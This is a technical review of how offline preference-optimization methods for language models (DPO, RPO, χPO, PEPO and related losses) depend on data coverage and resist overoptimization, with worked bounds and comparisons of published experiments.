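So a small coefficient still allows a clear improvement, but only through answers the reference policy already writes fairly often. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a comparator's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most √(C − 1) times the standard deviation of the rewards for the reference policy's own answers to the same prompt. With C = 2, the limit is one standard deviation.

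Trained models usually move much further than this. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiment, HyPO's model had a KL divergence of 49 from its reference policy. Since C is at least e^KL, its coefficient was at least 10²¹. That model would be useless as a comparator, even though it was better than DPO's. A single-policy guarantee can still hold, because it needs only some good policy close to the reference policy, such as best-of-16 sampling, which has a KL divergence of 1.8.

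*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) examines whether a condition on the reference policy alone could replace coefficients that depend on a comparator. One natural candidate is the share of the reference policy's answers that are good, which developers could estimate by sampling.

### Small changes over many tokens

The coefficient also grows quickly with the length of the answer. This happens, for example, when an answer is a series of choices between two options, and the reference policy gives both options equal probability while the comparator gives one a slightly higher probability each time.

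| Chance of the favoured option | C for one choice | C for 200 choices | C for 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.0004 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 1.01 | 7.3 | 21,000 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 2,600 | 10¹⁷ |
| 100% | 2 | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |

Jiang and Xie call the general problem the curse of horizon. The coefficient over H steps stays bounded only if each step's coefficient exceeds 1 by an amount that shrinks like 1/H. In this example, that amount is the square of the gap between the two options' probabilities, so the gap has to shrink like 1/√H. Keeping C at 2 limits the favoured option to a probability of 52.9% over 200 choices and 51.3% over 1,000. The limit is somewhat looser for real text, because the context nearly determines many of its tokens.

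This growth can make the learning problem look much harder than it is. Jiang and Xie give the example of a system with one state and two actions, where the data are collected by choosing actions at random. A moderately large dataset contains enough information to evaluate any policy, but an estimate based on the probability ratios of whole sequences still has variance exponential in sequence length.

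Preference data can have the same kind of structure. Suppose the true reward is a sum of contributions from the 200 choices, and the learner knows this. The coefficient in RPO's theorem compares reward errors rather than probabilities. For a comparator that always picks the favoured option, the square of RPO's coefficient is 100, while the ordinary coefficient is 10⁶⁰. Every comparison carries some information about all 200 contributions, so the data don't need to contain the comparator's exact answer.

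Nobody knows how much structure of this kind a real network uses. A language model's quality judgements surely carry over between similar answers, but the reward of a proof or a program is not a sum over tokens, since one wrong step can ruin the whole answer. χPO's theorem cannot use such structure.

Even the all-policy coefficient may be less demanding than it looks. Lee and colleagues restrict it to responses that would score highest under some reward function in the learner's class. If gibberish doesn't score highest under any of these functions, the data need not cover it. Lee and colleagues still find that pessimism improves the dependence on coverage, though it is harder to implement.

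### Numbers for the χPO bound

If β suits the comparator, and one ignores constants, χPO's theorem requires about

n = V² e^(4R) · C · log(M/δ) / s²

preference pairs for a regret of s, where M is the number of policies in the class. Take rewards between 0 and 1 (R = 1), implicit rewards with a range of V = 2, a comparator with C = 2 and a regret of 0.1. The requirement is then about 44,000 × log(M/δ) pairs.

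UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 pairs, which would be enough only if log(M/δ) were below 1.4. With δ = 0.05, log(M/δ) is about 3 even for a class of one policy. A class of 1,000 policies would need about 430,000 pairs, and the constants in the formal theorem raise this to the two billion mentioned earlier.

Real classes are much larger. A low-rank adapter with 10 million parameters stored in 16 bits has 2^160,000,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives about five trillion pairs. This estimate is too high, because many settings produce almost the same policy and a short training run can reach only some of them. But there is no accepted way to measure the effective size of the class that fine-tuning searches.

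The choice R = 1 is also generous, because it means the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. With R = 3, the best response wins 95% of the time, and the requirement for the same error relative to the reward range grows by a factor of about 3,000 (e^8).

Given these numbers, the theorem can't be used to choose a dataset size or certify a model. It is still useful for comparing algorithms, because it shows what determines how much data they need. The amount of data χPO needs does not depend on the coverage of the learned policy, whereas the amount DPO needs does. The counterexample in the chi-squared section shows that this is a real failure of DPO, not the result of a loose proof. The bound also supports some practical predictions, such as that pairs written by the model being trained should be more useful than the same number of pairs from elsewhere.

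In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage, though better mathematics could shrink the constants. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that have an imperfect reward model and can sample from the reference policy. It proves that if the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least ¼√C · ε, for any C of 16 or more that the reference policy allows. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.1 when C is 16 and 1 when C is 1,600. The paper adds that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's mistakes, so such results may be conservative for actual models.

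### When other models wrote the responses

UltraFeedback violates χPO's assumption that the reference policy π_ref wrote both responses in every pair. The violation is harmless if π_ref is close enough to π_data, the distribution that the responses came from. If π_ref is never more than B times as likely as π_data to give a response, then a policy's coverage coefficient measured against π_data is at most B times its coefficient measured against π_ref. Carrying this factor through χPO's proof multiplies the data requirement by B.

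For long answers, however, B is rarely small. In the earlier series of two-way choices, suppose the reference policy picks each option half the time, while the model that wrote the data picks the first option 60% of the time. Few people would notice the difference in a single choice, but over 200 choices B is 1.25²⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The mismatch also undermines the guarantee that training will not make a model much worse than it was. In this example, the reference policy's own coverage coefficient is about 3,500 instead of 1, so even the starting model is a poorly covered comparator.

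Barla and colleagues cite the mismatch to explain why PEPO did better than χPO and DPO+SFT on UltraFeedback. They say the gap narrows when the reference policy generates the responses, and they test this on a synthetic bandit problem. A stronger test would be to train language models on two sets of responses, one from the reference policy and one from other models, with the same prompts and annotator.

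RPO is less exposed, since the chosen responses can serve as its baseline, although its bound still favours comparators close to the reference policy.

### What the network can represent and what training finds

The theorems for χPO and RPO also assume realizability, which means that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the method's penalty, or that the reward class contains the true reward function. Barla and colleagues point out that this requires a very expressive class, because the optimum is taken over all possible policies.

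Realizability is a demanding assumption for a language model. The optimal policy raises or lowers the probability of every response according to its true quality, so the implicit reward of a network that could represent this policy would measure quality perfectly. A model that cannot distinguish a valid proof from a subtly flawed one does not satisfy the assumption on proofs. A larger policy class makes realizability more likely to hold but increases log M.

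If the assumption fails, more data may not help. Suppose the best implicit reward in the class has a root-mean-square error ε of 0.1. χPO's proof shows that the learned policy can be overrated by at most ε²/(2β), which is 0.5, or half the reward range, when β = 0.01. Shrinking β like 1/√n, as is usually advised, then makes this bound worse as the dataset grows, because more data no longer reduces the error. A developer who suspects that the model cannot represent the true reward should therefore be wary of very small values of β.

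The theorems also assume that training finds the policy with the lowest loss in the whole class, which nobody can verify for a large network. Missing that minimum by a small amount can matter a great deal, because when two responses are almost equally likely to win, an error of Δ in their difference in reward raises the expected loss by only about Δ²/8. A model whose loss on new pairs is 0.01 above the best attainable value can have a reward error of 0.28. Against a comparator with C = 2, that error allows a regret of about 0.4, not counting the regret from overrating the learned policy.

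The developer also has to choose β. With a single default value that shrinks like 1/√n, χPO can need up to C times as much data against a comparator with coefficient C as it would with β tuned to that comparator. This factor is up to 2.3 for best-of-4 sampling and up to 32 for best-of-64. Huang and colleagues prove that some value of β achieves the better rate against every comparator at once, but that value depends on the true rewards and on the coverage of each policy, which developers don't know.

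In practice, developers can train several models with different values of β and have people or another model judge the answers. A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within about three percentage points. This costs little and probably works better than any formula for choosing β, but it collects new preferences, so the procedure is no longer strictly offline.

### Preferences without a hidden reward

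All three guarantees rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a single reward. Real preferences can be cyclic when annotators disagree, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce a cycle. For example, if a third of annotators rank three answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two thirds of the time.

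Huang and colleagues' impossibility result for such preferences concerns the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They measure a policy's shortfall by its duality gap, which is the strongest opponent's score against the policy minus the policy's score against that opponent. Scores run from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory. For every method and dataset size, the expected gap is at least 1/8 on one of two problems, even though the learner knows that only two preference models are possible and each problem has a minimax winner with a coefficient of at most 2.

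A case with three responses shows why. The reference policy gives a and b half the time each and never gives d. In the data, a and b beat each other equally often. The unseen response d could relate to them in two ways:

| | d against a | d against b | Policy that never loses on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | wins 50% | wins 100% | Always a |
| Problem 2 | wins 100% | wins 50% | Always b |

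The dataset looks the same in both problems, so the learner has to pick one mixture of a and b for both. If it chooses a and b half the time each, d beats that mixture in 75% of comparisons. Any other mixture of a and b does worse in one of the problems. Adding d would help in both, but a learner that has never seen d has no reason to choose it, because d could just as well lose to everything.

The Bradley-Terry model excludes this situation. If a and b tie, they have the same reward, so d must have the same chance of beating each of them. Comparisons between covered responses are then enough to show which of them would do better against any opponent. Single-policy coverage may therefore not be enough when annotators have conflicting tastes, however much data developers collect.

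### The guarantees side by side

In the table, C is the comparator's ordinary coverage coefficient, P is the number of prompts and A is the number of possible responses.

| | RPO | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of required data with C | C² | C if β suits the comparator, otherwise C² | C |
| Growth with the reward range | About e^(4R) | V² e^(4R) | e^R |
| Function class | Convex classes of reward functions | Any class that contains the optimal policy and has bounded implicit rewards | Tabular only |
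| Growth with class size | log M | log M | P · A² |
| Knowledge of π_data | Samples from a baseline that the data cover | π_data must equal π_ref | None |
| Measure of regret | True reward | True reward | Reward minus the KL penalty |

PEPO has the best dependence on C, but this advantage matters only when each prompt has few possible responses. In the tabular setting, log M is about P · A, up to a logarithmic factor, so χPO's data requirement grows in proportion to A and PEPO's to A². With R = 1, V = 2 and C = 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, PEPO needs less data than untuned χPO only if each prompt has fewer than about 160 possible responses. (Barla and colleagues' comparison gives e^(2R) in χPO's data requirement, but squaring the bound gives e^(4R).) PEPO's proof also has the gap described earlier for responses that appear in no comparison.

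For Barla and colleagues, the most important open question is whether a DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes without knowledge of π_data. RPO comes close, but only for convex classes, so the question remains open for neural networks.

### Choosing the loss and sampling with caution

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) shows theoretically how the policy learned by DPO, IPO and related methods depends on the coverage of the data, the shape of the loss, and whether the loss normalizes log-probabilities by those of another policy. The shape matters because the logistic loss is nearly flat where one response almost always wins, so it barely penalizes errors in the size of a large reward gap. This flatness causes the exponential factors in the table. Barla and colleagues list losses with better curvature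 among the techniques that can help in practice but are not proven to prevent overoptimization.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and applies the caution when it generates answers. Ordinary best-of-N sampling has its own form of overoptimization, since more draws give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds its regret, up to constants, by

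R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

With R = 1, C = 2 and ε = 0.01, this has a minimum of 0.18 at about 150 draws and rises to 1, the whole reward range, at 10,000 draws. The paper also gives problems on which best-of-N actually degrades in this way.

The proposed replacement, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that χ² regularization would produce. It works in three steps.

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score each with the reward model r̂.
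2. Find the threshold λ at which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1 over those answers.
3. Draw fresh answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted.

The weights grow only linearly with the score, so a rare answer with an inflated score stays fairly rare. For the best β, the regret is of order √C · ε (0.014 in the example), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Once N is large enough, drawing more answers cannot raise the regret above the guaranteed bound. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

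This avoids some of the problems of training, because the answers come from the reference policy by construction and the network does not have to represent the optimal policy. But the reward model must be accurate on the reference policy's answers, which is doubtful if other models wrote its training data. The best β also depends on ε and C, which developers don't know, and each answer requires many samples.

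### Improving coverage during training

Developers who can collect new labels can change the coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and a DPO update on the new pairs produces the next policy.

They assume that log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization, and measure how far the current policy's weights are from those of the optimal policy. At a distance of r, the current policy covers the optimal one with a coefficient of at most e^(2r). This bound is about 22,000 when r is 5, 7.4 when r is 1 and 1.2 when r is 0.1. An update that brings the policy closer to the optimum therefore makes the next batch more informative, which allows a more accurate update. No explicit exploration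 bonus is needed.

An offline learner gets no such benefit. Kim and colleagues prove that when all the pairs come from the starting policy, any method needs on the order of C/ε² pairs in the worst case to bring the weights within ε of the optimum. If a different model wrote the responses, that model's coverage of the optimal policy replaces C. On-policy DPO needs only the larger of D²/ε² and C · log(D/ε) pairs, up to logarithmic factors, where D is an upper bound on the initial distance from the optimum. Ignoring constants, with C = 1,000, D = 5 and ε = 0.1, an offline method needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 3,900.

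The theory also suggests how to divide a labelling budget across batches. Early batches should be large because coverage is poor, and the last batch should be large because precision is the goal by then. The batches in between can be smaller. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

Even with on-policy training, the first batch needs about C pairs, so a policy with a coverage coefficient of e^100 is still unreachable. The analysis also assumes that labels follow the true preferences exactly. If an AI annotator has a systematic bias, such as favoring long answers, the policy converges to the biased preferences.

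Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that avoids the dependence on C. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to test every feature direction evenly. Two rounds are then enough, each with on the order of dD²/ε² pairs, where d is the number of features. Building the fixed distribution requires solving a design problem for each prompt over all possible responses, which is feasible for a small set of candidate answers but not for free-form text.

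## Does the supervised term reduce degradation in practice?

RPO's theorem gives no useful numbers for real text, so experiments have to show whether its supervised term helps a language model. The term could make the final model better than DPO's or keep quality from falling as training continues, but most experiments test only the final model.

### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, following the recipes for the Zephyr series of open chat models. The "beta" model started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and trained for one pass on UltraFeedback. The "gemma" model started from a fine-tuned Gemma-7B and trained for two passes on a smaller dataset, Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. The DPO and RPO runs had the same settings, except that RPO added the log-likelihood of the chosen responses with η = 0.005.

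| Model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, before training | 5.09 | 7.2% |
| Beta, DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Beta, RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Gemma, before training | 7.27 | 8.4% |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% |

GPT-4 also judged answers to 200 held-out prompts from each training dataset. Liu and colleagues discarded judgements they considered unusable, leaving 150 per series. RPO beat DPO in 56% of the remaining judgements for the beta series and 54% for the gemma series.

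These samples are too small to establish a difference. With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a 56% win rate is about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 64%. The interval for the gemma series runs from 46% to 62%. Pooling the two gives 55%, with an interval from 49% to 61%. Excluding a tie at a 56% win rate would take about 260 comparisons.

RPO is ahead in all four benchmark comparisons, which suggests a small gain. But its largest lead in the table is 2.1 points, and each model comes from a single training run. Xie and colleagues warned that a new random seed can move AlpacaEval win rates by 3 to 4 points.

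Liu and colleagues use different evidence to claim that RPO reduces overoptimization. They plot the log-probability of the chosen responses during training and show that it stays notably higher under RPO than under DPO. But RPO's extra term directly raises this quantity, so we would expect this result even if the answers did not improve. The paper does not plot answer quality over training. DPO also had not fallen below its starting point when training ended, since its answers beat the starting model's 77% of the time in the beta series and 67% in the gemma series.

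### Likelihood is a poor measure of quality

Shi, Land and colleagues tested the link between likelihood and quality in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. During training, they measured the likelihood of the better response in each validation pair and used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 433 prompts.

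Quality was often highest at a moderate likelihood. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the data with about a quarter less error than a straight line. For DPO and IPO, an excessive gap between the likelihoods of better and worse responses could accompany falling quality, especially after 1,000 steps, or about half a pass through UltraFeedback.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that when the likelihood of the better responses drops slightly, the model's answers become more varied, which seems to help on new prompts. If it drops too far, the model starts to favour tokens that people would not want. The entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them, often stopped rising and began to fall at about the point where DPO's and IPO's quality peaked. A developer could use this change as a signal to stop training.

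Higher likelihood did correlate with better scores on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. So imitation may help more when a task has a correct answer than when many answers would be equally good.

### When the chosen answers are correct

The best evidence for the supervised term comes from experiments on math problems. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama-2-70B-Chat write up to 30 solutions to each training problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, and trained the model on the DPO loss plus the average negative log-likelihood per token of the correct solution. They then repeated the process with the new model.

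The R in this method's name, Iterative RPO, stands for "reasoning", unlike the R in Liu and colleagues' RPO. Asadi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a third method, from Nvidia's Nemotron-4 work, which turns quality scores into soft preference labels. A reported gain from "RPO" may therefore be unrelated to the supervised term.

Pang and colleagues included the baseline that VPO's multiple-choice experiment lacked, a model trained only to imitate the chosen answers. The table gives percent test accuracy after one round on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH (a set of competition problems).

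| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the combined loss is 11.3 points better than DPO alone and 7.9 points better than imitation alone, so both parts contribute. On MATH, imitation alone accounts for most of the gain, and the remaining 0.9 points are within the sampling error of a 5,000-problem test.

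In the fourth row, DPO degraded the imitation-trained model, lowering its accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH. When Pang and colleagues added the supervised term and started from the same model, GSM8K accuracy rose to 73.1%. An initial round of SFT therefore did not make the term unnecessary. They plot only log-probabilities during training, so their results do not show when DPO's accuracy began to fall.

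The paper also suggests why SFT alone does less well. SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, presumably because the two share most of their wording. DPO with the supervised term raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

The recipe has an advantage over training on ordinary preference data because an answer key identifies the correct solutions and the model being trained wrote nearly all of them. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the supervised term is necessary when the responses come from other models, or how well the method would work on instructions with no clear best answer.

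Other reasoning results are weaker. In an additional test on the gemma series, Liu and colleagues averaged the supervised term over tokens and gave it a coefficient of 0.2. RPO reached 49.9% on GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO, but the two were nearly equal on ARC-Challenge and tied on a basic programming benchmark. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning preferences, and found no gain on GSM8K. The model scored 26.9% with the term and 27.5% without it, a difference well within sampling error.

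### Acting only when likelihood falls

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a more selective penalty. Let r_w and r_l be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is

−log σ( r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w) ).

The penalty is zero, and the loss equals DPO's, as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference policy. Once it becomes less likely than that, the loss pushes it up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response down. That is six times as strongly with λ = 5, the value Cho and colleagues took from the original work. The penalty therefore targets likelihood displacement directly, without rewarding further imitation of a response that is already likely enough.

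However, DPO-Positive's penalty does not remove the weakness in DPO's loss. In the three-response example, the policy that splits its probability between a and c assigns 0.5 to a, above the reference probability of 0.45, so both the penalty and the loss are zero. Even a policy that assigns only 0.01 to a has zero loss if it assigns nothing to b, because the infinite margin between a and b outweighs any finite penalty. Cho and colleagues saw the same weakness in a small network trained on four prompts with four responses each. DPO and DPO-Positive both failed to suppress some responses that were missing from the data, while DPO+SFT did better.

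Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the loss can fall when the model makes the rejected response less likely. In the loss, they replace π(y_l|x) with a weighted average of that probability and the reference policy's. With equal weights, lowering the rejected response's probability from its reference value to zero halves this average, which adds only 0.07 to the gap at β = 0.1. To reduce the loss much further, the model has to raise the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has all the probability, so it excludes both of the bad policies above.

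Their scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, differ only slightly:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO+SFT | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported each method's result at its best combination of learning rate and training length. IFEval has 541 prompts, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence. Selecting the best run also hides any decline later in training.

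### Imitating answers no better than the model's own

In 2026, Im and colleagues found that the supervised term can do serious harm. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
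| DPO+SFT | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

The standard errors are about half a percentage point or less, so the drop on Llama from 18.8% to 4.1% is not sampling noise. DPO+SFT had also trailed PEPO on this dataset.

One likely cause is the quality of the chosen responses. "Chosen" means only that a response was better than the one it was paired with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through extensive preference training, so many of the chosen responses from UltraFeedback's pool of models may have been worse than its own. DPO can still learn from such a pair because it needs only the difference between the two responses, but the supervised term trains the model to reproduce the better one, including its faults. Liu and colleagues' beta model started from a win rate of 7.2%, so it had more to gain from imitating the chosen responses.

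OLMo fits this explanation less well. It started from an even lower win rate, and although its raw win rate rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7%, its length-controlled score fell.

The weight on the supervised term probably mattered too. Im and colleagues chose their settings using an older version of AlpacaEval, on which Llama scored 90.0% before training, 91.7% with DPO and 76.4% with DPO+SFT. With a small enough weight, DPO+SFT would have scored about the same as DPO, so their search apparently did not include one. The implicit reward of the Llama model trained with DPO+SFT also ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Imitation seems to have overwhelmed the preference signal. These results are evidence against heavy weights, but they do not rule out a gain from a weight as light as the one Liu and colleagues used.

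The supervised term looked better on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Averaged over seven of these tests, DPO+SFT raised accuracy by 3.9 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Llama, while DPO lowered it by 2.8 and 3.3. On OLMo, DPO+SFT did worse, lowering accuracy by 4.9 points compared with 1.6 for DPO. The collapse in the Llama model's written answers does not show up in these benchmarks.

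N-DPO, Im and colleagues' method, penalizes any rise or fall in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses from its original value, after adjusting for length. The model can then learn the preference without moving probability into or out of the pair. N-DPO beat DPO on all three models in the table. Im and colleagues report that length normalization alone did less well, so the penalty itself seems to help. Preventing large shifts in likelihood may be more useful than steadily raising the likelihood of the chosen response.

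### Choosing the weight

The coefficients in different papers are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues' main experiments use the log-probability of the whole response, while Pang and colleagues divide it by the response's length. For a 200-token response and β = 0.1, Pang and colleagues' coefficient of 1 corresponds to η = 0.05 in RPO's formula, ten times Liu and colleagues' setting. At the start of training, the upward push on the chosen response is then 10% stronger than the downward push on the rejected one, compared with 1% under Liu and colleagues' setting.

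Large developers have used the term in released models. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a coefficient of 0.2 and describes the term as similar to Pang and colleagues'. Meta says it added the term to preserve the desired formatting and keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely. Nvidia also used a supervised term for Nemotron-4. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese models, gives a coefficient of 0.2, with β = 0.1 and one pass through the data, and calls the term crucial for performance. If these coefficients apply to the loss averaged over tokens, 0.2 corresponds to η = 0.01 for a 200-token answer. If they apply to the summed loss, it corresponds to η = 2, and the supervised push is four times as strong as DPO's from the start.

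This ambiguity also affects Cho and colleagues' criticism that, with β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1, the supervised push on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's. That is true if the supervised loss is summed over tokens. If it is averaged over 200 tokens, DPO's push is ten times as strong at first, and the supervised push overtakes it only when the model predicts the preference with more than 95% confidence. In either case, they are right that with a fixed coefficient, the supervised term makes up a growing share of each update as the model learns a pair.

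Cho and colleagues also map the loss for one pair at four values of the supervised term's coefficient, with reference probabilities of 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, the loss looks almost the same as DPO's. A coefficient of 1 guides the model towards the chosen response, and at 10 the supervised term dominates. Any positive coefficient puts the minimum at the right policy, but with a small one the loss slopes only slightly towards it. With a coefficient of 0.01, raising the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 1 lowers the supervised part of the loss by only 0.009.

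Shi and colleagues provide the most direct test of how the supervised term's weight affects quality during training. They tested four weights at each of three values of β and tracked quality over one pass through UltraFeedback. The term had little effect on quality when it barely changed the likelihood of the better responses. They conclude that the term can control likelihood, and suggest adjusting its weight during training based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

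*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also tested different weights. In its ablations, the supervised term made training more stable but could cause overfitting on simple examples. The most stable option was SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO, which had the lowest final loss and the highest accuracy at ranking pairs. But the same sequence lowered accuracy in Pang and colleagues' maths experiments, and neither loss nor ranking accuracy reliably indicates answer quality.

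### Training for longer

*LookAlike* (2025), which trains models to write plausible wrong options for maths questions, reports that DPO often gets worse after a few passes through the data. It attributes RPO's limitations to conflicting updates, since learning to rank two answers can require different changes from learning to predict the next token. Its method alternates between SFT and DPO after each batch or each pass, and produced more consistent results than RPO or DPO-Positive. The task is narrow and requires the model to match each wrong option to a particular mistake.

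In a much harsher test, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, for 100 passes, with a learning rate at least 50 times higher than in their main experiments. With a coefficient of 1, DPO+SFT pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%. Its KL divergence from the starting model reached 347, close to DPO's 372. DPO-Positive reached 240 and Bounded-DPO reached 177.

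They also asked each model to solve X² + 3 = 12. DPO repeated one line of the equation, DPO+SFT wrote a long string of meaningless fractions, and DPO-Positive answered 0.8. Bounded-DPO gave the correct answer, 3 or −3. One question is too few to measure quality, and few developers would train this way. But the KL figures show that raising the likelihood of the chosen responses did not keep the model close to where it started.

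## Do chi-squared and ensemble objectives keep quality from falling in long training?

Most tests of the supervised term scored only finished models. The χPO and PEPO experiments test for overoptimization much better because they measured quality throughout training and continued past the point where DPO's answers get worse. In long or loosely constrained runs, quality held up far better with both methods than with DPO. With sensible settings, the advantage is smaller, and χPO may have none.

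### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o then compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order. The table gives the final models' win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
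|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the two methods differ by less than either standard error. χPO's lead grows to about 6 points after two passes and 10 after four, but its own win rate falls 8.5 points between one pass and four. The table omits the starting model's win rate, so it doesn't show whether χPO's 48.0% is still an improvement.

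With β = 0.005, DPO is close to useless after one pass and keeps getting worse, while χPO stays between 50.6% and 52.8% with no clear trend. So what χPO offers in this experiment is tolerance of bad settings. A developer who already trained DPO for one pass with β = 0.05 would gain almost nothing by switching, and one who picked β badly would gain a great deal. (The paper says χPO is robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of ten.)

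The researchers also tracked win rates every 250 steps over a two-pass run. DPO peaked after about half a pass, with a lot of variation between seeds, and then declined. χPO improved smoothly and levelled off during the second pass. These curves are better evidence than the table because they follow the same runs over time, while the table's rows come from separate runs with different learning-rate schedules and, for χPO, different link functions.

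### What the same β hides

Two methods run with the same β can end up at different distances from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues measured a much lower KL divergence for χPO than for DPO at the same β. They present this as a strength of χPO, but it also means that the rows of the table compare a tightly constrained policy with a loosely constrained one.

We can make a rough correction using the link functions that the researchers selected for χPO from four candidates per setting. Assuming again that their table of settings lists 1 + α, we can calculate how far a response's log-probability must move before the model predicts a 73% preference. The middle column gives this distance if only the chosen response's log-probability moves, and the right column gives it if only the rejected response's does.

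| Method and setting | Rise in the chosen response | Fall in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| χPO, β = 0.05, one pass | 9.7 | 19 |
| χPO, β = 0.05, two passes | 2.9 | 19 |
| χPO, β = 0.05, four passes | 12 | 190 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 200 | 200 |
| χPO, β = 0.005 | 21 | 1,990 |

By this measure, χPO with β = 0.005 targets about the same increase in the chosen response's probability as DPO with β = 0.05. At these settings, DPO's win rate is 5 points higher than χPO's after one pass (55.8% against 50.6%), 2.5 points lower after two, and almost 14 points lower after four. χPO's stability therefore doesn't seem to come only from a stronger KL penalty. This stability comes with a lower peak, since χPO's best win rate at the looser setting is below DPO's best.

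The right column suggests that some of the stability may not come from the chi-squared term. When γ, the weight on the logarithm, is 1, χPO lets a model fit a pair by making the rejected response very unlikely, about as easily as DPO does. With γ = 0.1 this is nearly impossible, because even a huge fall in the rejected response's probability adds little to the gap. The search selected γ = 0.1 in exactly the four settings where the risk of overoptimization was greatest: all three runs with β = 0.005, and the four-pass run with β = 0.05. χPO's theorem barely depends on γ, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not capture γ's practical effects. An ablation that varied only γ would help show how much of the stability comes from it.

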